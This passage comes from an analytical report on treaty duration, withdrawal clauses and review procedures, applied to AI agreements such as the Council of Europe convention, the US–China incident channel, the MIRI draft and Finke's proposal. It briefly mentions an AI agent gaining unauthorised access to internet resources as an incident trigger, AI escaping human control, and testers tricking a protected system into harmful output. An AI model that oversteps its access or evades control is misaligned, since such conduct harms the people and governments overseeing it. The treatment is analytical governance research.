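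The sample has only nine exits from security treaties, too few for a separate statistical analysis, so Schmidt adds a case study. In 1966 France withdrew from an agreement on the status of NATO forces. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials not to retaliate, but some of them still pushed for harsher terms in the talks that followed. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, then returned to the earlier level by 1972, two years after Charles de Gaulle's death. The decline may have depended on de Gaulle, although a change of leader makes little difference across the whole sample.

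The finding may not extend to bilateral arms control. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty with the United States during the notice period for the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, when Schmidt's account predicts it would have been less willing to cooperate. Neither country can turn to a more reliable partner when only those two can make the bargain. In investment, companies may be the ones to react to a withdrawal. Huikuri and Shim cite research showing that investors reduce or redirect their investment when a country terminates its treaties.

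### Why the data cannot identify the best clause

Negotiators choose a treaty's exit clause along with its other terms, considering how likely the parties are to want to leave. Suppose that 100 treaties with exit clauses lose eight members in a decade, while 100 treaties without them lose one. The clauses may have encouraged states to leave, but the same difference could appear if negotiators included them mainly in treaties on subjects where they expected trouble. Those treaties might have lost as many members, or suffered more cheating, without the clauses.

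Helfer's database excludes treaties that have no exit clause, so researchers cannot use it to compare states that had a right to leave with states that did not.

The claim that exit clauses attract more members is just as difficult to test, even with environmental treaties, many of which are open to every country and whose members are easy to count. Suppose those with a withdrawal clause averaged 60 parties and those without averaged 40. The clause might have had no influence, because drafters who hope for worldwide membership often start from standard final clauses, which usually provide for withdrawal. Their treaties might attract more parties because the subject concerns every country. A convincing test would compare treaties that were alike in subject, ambition and cost but differed in their exit terms for some unrelated reason.

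The records also omit some of the most relevant behaviour. They do not count a government as having left if it stops complying without giving notice or only threatens to leave. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which limited airlines' liability for accidents, and cancelled the notice after obtaining the changes it wanted. Helfer excluded such cancelled notices, so his figures understate how often governments use exit to bargain. The UN register also does not list individual states' actions for more than 60 per cent of amendments and of treaties with restricted membership.

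These gaps can make exit clauses look more effective than they are. The departing state failed to give the notice the treaty required in only two of Schmidt's 222 cases. In 2003 Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China left the International Rice Commission without the required six months' notice. But a state that follows the procedure is more likely to appear in the register than one that walks away, so Schmidt thinks the data probably omit the worst violations.

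The largest gap in these samples is treaties that were never concluded. If negotiations fail because one side insists on permanence and the other on a ten-year term, there is no treaty or withdrawal to count. Koremenos's theory predicts that the right clause would have saved some of those negotiations. Evidence for that has to come from records of individual talks, such as those on Italy's objection to a permanent NPT in 1967 and the compromise that led Italy to vote for the treaty.

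## Term, exit and review in existing and proposed AI agreements

The first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence has no end date, lets any party leave on a little over three months' notice and had not entered into force by September 2026. The United States and China have started a dialogue on AI but have not announced a term or an exit clause for it. Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit the most advanced AI systems, but disagree about how long such a treaty should last and how a state should be able to leave it.

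### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention obliges its parties to ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. It does not limit how powerful an AI system may be.

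The convention has no article on duration, so it continues indefinitely. Any party may denounce it at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The notice period is three months from receipt, and the denunciation takes effect on the first day of the following month. A state whose notice arrived on 10 March, for example, would leave on 1 July.

A Conference of the Parties reviews the convention and can recommend how to interpret it and consider changes to it. The conference meets at no fixed interval. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when the organisation's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks. The committee must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it, so a single government can block a change. States that want stricter rules can instead adopt a separate treaty under the convention, as governments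 did for the ozone layer.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By September 2026 only the European Union had ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications were still needed, at least three of them from member states. The convention would enter into force three to four months after the fifth ratification. If that ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

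Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is binding in form, but governments can improve their reputation by signing it without changing much at home. Signatories still have a preliminary duty not to defeat its purpose. Portfolio suggests that some governments hesitate to ratify because entry into force would start the work of the conference, which could gradually develop shared expectations of what the convention requires. If so, the easy exit does not reassure them enough to outweigh their worry about review. Parliaments are also often slow to ratify treaties, so the delay is only weak evidence against the theory that a right to leave attracts members.

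### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the talks went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November, however, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but it did not seem particularly interested, and the talks stopped without either government having to give notice.

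Talks on AI between the United States and China resumed in 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

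In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

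Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

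Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. The Chinese account mentions only keeping AI under human control.

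Without a written agreement, neither government has a notice period to observe. Either can end the dialogue by not turning up, and the channel by not answering. Russia's promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles had the same weakness. However, the two presidents could start the dialogue quickly because they did not need the US Senate's consent. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, and Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

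### A permanent treaty with a costly exit

The most detailed draft of a treaty to limit AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. They think this could take decades.

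Their treaty would ban the training of any new AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. An Executive Council would govern the treaty with help from a technical body, and its only members initially would be the United States and China.

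Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. A party may withdraw under the usual supreme-interests clause, but it must give twelve months' notice, four times what the NPT requires. During those months it must cooperate with the technical body and the council so that they can certify it will be unable to build dangerous AI after withdrawal. In particular, it must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still take "protective actions" against it if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

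The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of *Article XV* with the same terms but a different supervising body.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up chips goes beyond any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find. They justify it mainly by arguing that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could threaten every country. They also fear that if one state left to race ahead, others would follow. Removing the chips during the notice period is meant to reduce the need for force later.

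Barriers to leaving an AI agreement may fail, as sanctions did with North Korea. States that want stronger protection could install switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. They could also make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

### What a departed state still owes

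Under general treaty law, withdrawal releases a state from further duties under the treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise. The duty to give up chips is consistent with this rule because the state must carry it out while the treaty still binds it. The weakness is that Article XV does not make withdrawal conditional on giving up the chips. A state could refuse to hand them over, wait twelve months and leave with them, though it would remain responsible for the breach.

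A treaty cannot impose duties on an outside state without that state's consent. The draft partly avoids this problem by not requiring a departed state to keep obeying the limits. It allows the remaining parties to take protective action against that state, as they could against one that had never joined, and bars them from retaliating against one another for doing so. Sanctions and visa bans are often lawful even without such a clause.

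Military strikes are much harder to justify. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it overrides other treaties. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 and argue that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not one. States have long disagreed about whether they may use force before an attack begins. The parties to an AI treaty can record their opinion on that question, but they cannot settle it for a state that has left.

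The draft cites as a precedent the sanctions that Resolution 1718 imposed on North Korea after it announced its exit from the NPT. Those sanctions were based on the UN Charter, not the NPT, so they are a good precedent for Security Council sanctions but a poor one for a strike by a single government. The Council could not act against the United States or China if either left the AI treaty, because both have a veto.

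These terms also remove most of the insurance that Helfer sees in an exit clause. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it could start building missile defences the next day. A state that left the MIRI treaty would be worse off than before it joined, since it would also lose the chips it had used for permitted purposes. A government that expected to want its chips back might refuse to join, or secretly keep some. The authors would answer that an easy exit defeats the purpose of the treaty if one departure can lead to human extinction. That answer is strong if governments see the danger as the authors do, but the authors accept that in 2025 the American and Chinese governments did not.

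### When the limits could be lifted

Article XV does not set a condition for ending the treaty. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several, though they leave the details open:

- researchers have a record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
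- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- the world has created a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI

Governments might also want to deal first with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. According to the commentary, a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

Under the draft, the Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, and the amendment takes effect without ratification by the other parties. The United States and China could therefore agree to lift the limits at any time, and either could block their removal indefinitely. Other countries can only make recommendations until the council admits them as members. This procedure is much faster than an ordinary amendment, but it protects other countries less than the Montreal Protocol does, because the protocol's voting rule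 prevents industrialised countries from imposing an adjustment on developing ones.

The technical body can change definitions and methods, such as those behind the limits on training, unless the council vetoes the change. The council must also invite all parties to a review conference every three years, which may be too slow. The computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If this continued, by the first review a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to match a system that had needed 27 times as many when the treaty began. The authors want to restrict research partly for this reason, and they accept that reviews may have to be more frequent.

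Finke argues that proposals to limit AI have given too little attention to how the limits would be weakened or ended, because their writers naturally began with the restrictions. He adds that some people see this as a barrier to any agreement. The criticism applies only partly to the MIRI draft, which has a procedure for lifting limits and a list of possible conditions. But the conditions are not in Article XV, and the list omits details that a government asked to stop a profitable industry would want, such as how many years of success would be enough and who would count as an expert.

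### Finke's grading of seven conditions

Finke starts from a limit on computation like MIRI's and assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed but some weaker states have not. In this scenario, no signatory can switch off another's chips, so countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. He looks for a *relaxation condition*, a test that must be met for the limit to be raised.

He found no test of this kind in his survey of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. The treaties set out how a state may leave before the aim is achieved, but not how the parties would know they had achieved it. He misstates the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three, and he says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, although the Washington treaty was then less than thirteen years old.

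Finke judges each condition by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well the condition reflects whether the risks have fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to influence the result. *Verifiability* is how clearly the parties can tell whether the condition has been met. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom the condition leaves a state that changes its mind. *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked before.

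| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must agree to end the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One shared worldwide project to build AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
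| Better preparedness for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left for later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is an inaccurate way to decide when to lift restrictions on AI, because reaching a date is no evidence that AI has become safer. It also gives companies and other groups an obvious moment to lobby for or against renewal. A test based on incidents is easier to manipulate, since anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident. A period without incidents under the restrictions would also be poor evidence that more powerful systems would be safe.

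Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI. It scores highest on accuracy, but the parties would find it difficult to define. One possible test is whether people can trick a system into producing harmful output. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Parties that relied on the first result would have relaxed a treaty's limits too early.

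The grades are one author's qualitative judgements, and the method cannot show which condition is best. Finke describes the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but grades it medium in his table. The ranking also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. If low scores one point, medium two and high three, and all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, and preparedness has 8. Finke considers accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If these have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, preparedness comes first with 23 points, and the fixed time limit has 19. Finke does not add up the grades himself, but his order of importance helps explain why he does not recommend a time limit alone.

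### Finke's five-year term

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which the parties would have to accept jointly. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, a period based on how quickly a rival could build a large data centre.

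Finke's proposal takes its two stages from the ozone treaties, but it would impose the limits at once and leave the conditions for lifting them until later.

| | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties during notice | Give up or disable large chip clusters | No special duties |
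| Relaxing the limits | Executive Council, by consensus | All parties, on conditions proposed by a new body |

If such an agreement entered into force on 1 January 2028, the parties would have until 1 January 2033 to accept the conditions, or until 2035 with the extension. Finke does not explain what happens if they still disagree then. He mentions only one extension, so the limits would presumably lapse even though experts had failed to agree on how to make AI safe. His suggested variation, which would require the consent of only some signatories, makes a deadlock less likely but allows the others to be outvoted.

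Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If no such country existed, he would omit the right, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But the Washington treaty allowed any one of its five parties to end it for all of them from the end of 1936, which is a broader right than the one Finke would omit.

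### Starting with an interim agreement

Some proposals begin with smaller commitments. Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage route, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most dangerous systems once a year and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come in the third and fourth stages. In the last two, the governments would prepare for superintelligence and then build it safely. The incident channel planned in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. None of the stages has a deadline, so the two governments could stop after any of them.

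In 2025, the research organisation Forethought proposed Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model for an international AI project. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement, before they knew how the technology would develop or how to share control of it. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and aimed to have them in force by January 1970.

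The negotiators missed that target by three years, and the permanent agreement did not take effect until February 1973. Intelsat kept operating because the interim agreement had no end date and remained in force until its replacement was ready. Under Finke's terms, a similar delay would outlast the two-year extension, so the limits on AI would end before the parties had agreed on what should replace them.

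## Comparing a fixed term with permanence and review for AI

Governments that agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI systems would have to decide how long the cap should last and who could change it. No such agreement exists, so a comparison of designs must rely on reasoning from the clauses themselves and from what happened under similar clauses in other treaties. AI changes faster than warships or refrigerants did, so the length of each period in the treaty matters more.

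### Four designs

Suppose that four treaties have the same cap, the same inspections and the same supreme-interests clause, which requires six months' notice and a statement of reasons. They differ only in their duration and in how the parties can change the cap:

- The *five-year term* ends after five years unless every party agrees to renew it.
- The *consensus treaty* has no end date. The parties review it every two years and can change the cap only if all of them agree.
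- The *majority treaty* has no end date either. After each two-yearly review, two-thirds of the parties can change the cap for everyone, provided they include most of the states that can train the most powerful systems.
- The *long term* lasts 15 years, with a joint review after two. If every party confirms, a new 15-year term begins. If one refuses, the treaty continues and the parties review it every year.

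The majority treaty's double majority comes from the Montreal Protocol, and the long term's review comes from the USMCA. If the United States and China were the only parties, a two-thirds vote would require both of them, so the majority treaty would work exactly like the consensus treaty. The same would be true of a worldwide treaty if only those two could train the most powerful systems. If five states could train them, three of the five could help to outvote the United States, China or both.

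### Four events

The entries in this table are reasoning, not findings.

| Event | Five-year term | Consensus treaty | Majority treaty | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger proves smaller than feared | Cap ends by year five | One party can keep the cap in place | Majority can raise the cap | One party can keep the cap until year 15 |
| The cap proves too loose | No scheduled review before renewal | Review every two years, but one party can block a change | Majority can tighten the cap, but outvoted parties may leave | Review after two years, but one party can block a change |
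| A non-party catches up | All agree to raise the cap, or some leave | All agree to raise the cap, or some leave | Majority can raise the cap before anyone leaves | All agree to raise the cap, or some leave |
| A new government wants out | It can wait for the treaty to end, or give notice | It has to give notice and reasons | It has to give notice and reasons | It can refuse to renew, with no early effect, or give notice |

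If the danger proved smaller than feared, some parties might still want to keep the cap. A country with few chips benefits when a richer rival cannot use all its chips. Under the consensus treaty or the long fixed term, that country could block a change, and the others would have to leave the treaty to escape the cap. If a majority vote were enough, the parties could raise the cap much sooner. For example, the Montreal Protocol's Copenhagen adjustment took effect ten months after the vote.

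A strict cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the improvement at about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would be 12 times as effective after two years and 525 times as effective after five. The parties to a five-year treaty could agree to amend it earlier, but nothing would oblige them to meet.

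Duration matters least when a non-party catches up. All the parties would probably want a higher cap, so even a consensus rule might work, unless one of them was allied with the newcomer. If they could not agree, the withdrawal notice period would determine how soon a worried party could respond.

A new government that wanted to leave would find the five-year term easiest, because it could let the treaty lapse without accusing anyone. But the treaty might end before that government took office. If it entered into force on 1 January 2028, it would end on 1 January 2033, nineteen days before the inauguration of the American president elected in November 2032. The long term gives mildly dissatisfied governments a way to complain without ending the treaty. A government determined to leave would give six months' notice under any of the four designs.

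The majority treaty works best in the first three events. It is also the hardest to conclude, because a state would have to accept in advance that others could tighten or loosen limits that affect its security.

### Fifteen doublings in five years

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It calls this length the *time horizon*. On METR's original chart, it doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurement, dated 20 November 2026, and describes progress as rapid and increasingly difficult to measure.

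At one doubling every four months, there would be 15 doublings in five years and one and a half in a six-month notice period. The last column of the table uses the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, which Whitfill and his co-authors cite for 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Doublings at four months | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months' notice | 1 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
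| Six months' notice | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Twelve months' notice | 3 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years to a first review | 6 | 64 times | 11 times |
| Five-year term | 15 | 32,768 times | 380 times |

At the faster rate, with a doubling every four months, a system that could handle one-hour tasks at the start of a five-year treaty would handle 32,768-hour tasks by the end, equivalent to about 16 years of full-time work. A 15-year term would contain 45 doublings, which is too far to extrapolate the trend.

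The doubling rate seems fairly robust as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change either way would mean between 13.6 and 16.7 doublings in five years. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

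It is less clear that the tests represent ordinary work. *Newsroom America* reports that METR also asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real research tasks are messier than benchmarks. It cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of tasks that systems completed 80 per cent of the time. In that data, the length grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

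### Why a cap would change the trend

The trend describes years in which developers used more and more computing power, and a cap is meant to stop that growth. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a system's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also require computation. The time horizon therefore grows in proportion to total research computation. If growth in computation halved, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, and five years would contain 7.5 doublings instead of 15.

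A cap on individual training runs would leave developers free to run more small experiments, so in this model it would slow progress without stopping it. The evidence for the model is limited. One prediction was tested on two families of language models, and the relationship was roughly linear, with some levelling off at the top. The model is also built on the assumption that computation, not labour, limits progress on algorithms. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips.

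A METR review of Anthropic casts some doubt on that assumption. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence before publication, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement.

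If METR is right, a cap on training might slow progress less than the model predicts, because researchers could keep using the AI assistants they already had. But the cap would also delay better assistants. Negotiators therefore cannot assume either 15 doublings in five years or none, which supports an early review under any of the four designs.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

A long agreement may also need stricter inspections as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI systems altogether, which goes further than a cap on training. In this model, if the country that is six months behind secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to overtake the halted leader, partly because it could no longer learn from the leader's new discoveries.

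Chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the same secret project would need only 8.6 months if it began after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The later it began, the less time inspectors would have to find it.

In the paper's main example, each government values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes work and the race begins. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2. This falls to 2.5, the value of cooperation, when *p* is about 32 per cent, so a detection probability of that size is enough to deter a government that reasons this way.

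To keep the probability at 32 per cent as the time for detection shrinks, the countries have to inspect more intensively and pay more. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more cooperation is worth to it than a race. With Gan's assumed inspection costs, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the secret project would need 6.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation can last for 31.8 months.

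The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, one of the proposals Gan examines, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Even with the cheaper inspections, cooperation in the example would break down little more than halfway through those 60 months. The exact timing means little because, as Gan concedes, no evidence guides the assumptions about how much governments value survival and control. With a detection rate of 32 per cent, a government that cheated anyway would also go undetected about two times in three.

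Gan's mechanism is more persuasive than the dates. If chips accumulate, an inspection standard that works in the first year may be too slow in the third. Gan suggests a standard that changes over time, an earlier restart or additional safeguards. Article VI of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, includes one such safeguard. It would let the governing council limit annual chip production so that no party could build up a stock that shortened its path to superintelligence after withdrawal. In Gan's model, if the stock of chips were fixed, the inspection standard would not become too slow over time.

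### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke settles on four months' notice so that a party can be free of the cap in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. He imagines that such a country, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a facility for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest construction of a leading facility so far took about four.

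Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May, and a party finds out on 1 February and gives notice that day. With a four-month notice period, the party is free of the cap on 1 June, one month after the outsider finishes. With a twelve-month period, it would stay under the cap until the following February, nine months after the outsider finishes.

Finke's four-month figure assumes that the signatories have no reliable way to foresee or prevent the outsider's project. If they tracked chips around the world, they would get earlier warning and could accept longer notice. Faster construction would require shorter notice, as would a low cap, since a rival could build a data centre of that size more quickly. Finke puts four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so it would be short but not unusual.

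The MIRI draft's twelve-month withdrawal period is meant to allow time to remove or disable the departing state's chips and chipmaking equipment. The draft puts the equipment under stricter export rules than the chips. Chips typically last only a few years, but a state that joined, acquired factories and then left could keep producing new ones.

A longer notice period gives the remaining parties more protection and the departing party less. At one doubling every four months, a departing state would remain under the cap for one doubling under Finke's terms and for three under MIRI's. Gan calculates that an outsider six months behind but with equal computing power would overtake a halted leader in 4.4 months, long before MIRI's twelve months' notice ran out.

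A long notice period gives the remaining states only limited protection against a head start by the departing state. If one party gives notice on 1 March and another follows on 1 April, the first is free of the treaty a month before the second, whether the notice period is four months or twelve. Long notice also offers little protection if the departing state suspends the treaty, as the United States and Russia did with the INF Treaty.

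Negotiators could require four months' notice of withdrawal when an outsider is approaching the cap and twelve months otherwise. The parties would then need someone to decide whether an outsider was in fact approaching the cap. If the departing state could decide this alone, it would probably always choose the shorter period.

### The case for a term

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge this and set their cap low as a precaution. Koremenos's learning model suggests that parties facing this uncertainty should limit the treaty's duration and renegotiate once they know more.

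A cap prevents the parties from learning what they most need to know, because nobody would train the larger systems whose safety is in question. They would find out whether inspections work and how fast safety research progresses, but after five years they might be almost as uncertain about the larger systems as when they signed. This weakens the case for a fixed term but does not remove it, because the parties would still learn a good deal about one another from five years of inspections.

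A fixed term also limits the damage from rules that turn out to be bad or favour one group. Finke assumes that American AI companies are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A cap agreed then would suit some countries better than others, and under the MIRI draft only the United States and China would initially sit on the governing council. Countries without large chip clusters might reasonably refuse to make that arrangement permanent.

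The countries with the weakest position in an AI treaty might not gain much from an end date, though. The nuclear powers disarmed little under the NPT's 25-year term, and these weaker countries might also be the ones most afraid of the treaty ending. A right to join the council after a set number of years would address their complaint more directly.

Governments may also find a temporary commitment easier to accept. Finke expects their assessments of AI to change more quickly than their views on most other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. Defenders of permanence can answer that an ordinary withdrawal clause already provides one, but under MIRI's clause a departing state would lose its chips. If negotiators want such a heavy penalty for leaving, an end date becomes much more valuable, because it may be the only way for a government to recover its freedom without losing its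 data centres.

Gan's simulations suggest that most of the benefit of a pause could come early. When both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A joint pause of one year reduces it to 27 per cent, two years to 7 per cent, three to 2.3 per cent and four to 1.5 per cent. These figures apply if the danger ends for both countries once either of them safely develops AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If each country has to develop such AI safely itself, a two-year pause leaves the probability at 79 per cent. A short term therefore looks sufficient only if one country's success protects both.

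### The case for permanence

A known end date gives everyone a reason to prepare for the race that may follow. Finke points out that the parties may have to extend the limits to cover those preparations, which would make enforcement harder. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year term. As soon as the treaty ended, a developer could then go from training runs at the cap to a far larger one without testing anything in between.

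Chips would also accumulate under a permanent treaty, unless it limited their production, but companies would have less reason to buy chips if they did not know when they could use them. Supporters of a fixed term could reply that the treaty could lift the cap gradually. If the cap doubled every month after the term ended, the same thousandfold increase would take ten months, and testers could examine the systems at each step.

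An end date discourages cheating through a secret project that could not overtake the leader before the pause ends. If a pause has five months left and a secret project would need 5.7 months to overtake the leader, the leader will resume work before the project succeeds, so there is less to gain from starting it. Open preparation for the end of the pause is harder to discourage because it breaks no rule.

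Permanence also prevents parties from demanding concessions in return for renewing the treaty. In an AI treaty, the country with the most unused chips would have the least to fear from a lapse and could demand the most. A party to a permanent treaty could make the same demand by threatening to leave, but it would have to give notice and reasons, whereas under the five-year term it only has to refuse to renew.

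The greatest risk of a fixed term is that it will end during a crisis, as New START's did during the war in Ukraine. AI itself might even cause the crisis, for example through a major cyberattack that each side blamed on the other. All the parties would then have to agree to keep the cap when they trusted each other least.

This risk would be smaller if the treaty continued after five years unless a majority voted to end it, like the "red light" option for the NPT. A quarrel would then leave the cap in place. Negotiators could also let the cap expire but keep the inspections, so that each government could still see whether the other was preparing a large training run. Both solutions make the term less temporary, and a government that wanted a guaranteed end date might reject them.

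### Evidence in place of a date

Both sides could agree to lift the cap when evidence shows that doing so is safe. Finke considers one test in which a council of experts estimates the likelihood of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. He objects that governments and experts may weigh unemployment against the danger of uncontrolled AI differently, and that a government may want to be more or less cautious than the council. Either disagreement would feel like a loss of sovereignty.

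The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. For example, the parties might require a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. Many developers consider such proofs unachievable for advanced systems, so this condition could amount to a permanent cap. The parties might also require that researchers be able to explain a system's outputs by identifying all the concepts it uses, but researchers have not yet agreed on a precise test for that.

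The parties could also tighten the cap in response to evidence. The MIRI draft lets its technical body test systems trained within the limits to see whether the limits need revising. To offset a 3.5-fold improvement in algorithms each year, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ operations to about 2.9 × 10²³ after one year and 6.7 × 10²¹ after four. The cap would then ban some training runs below 10²² operations, which the draft does not monitor. Tightening the cap can therefore compensate for better algorithms for only a few years unless the parties also restrict research or monitor much smaller clusters.

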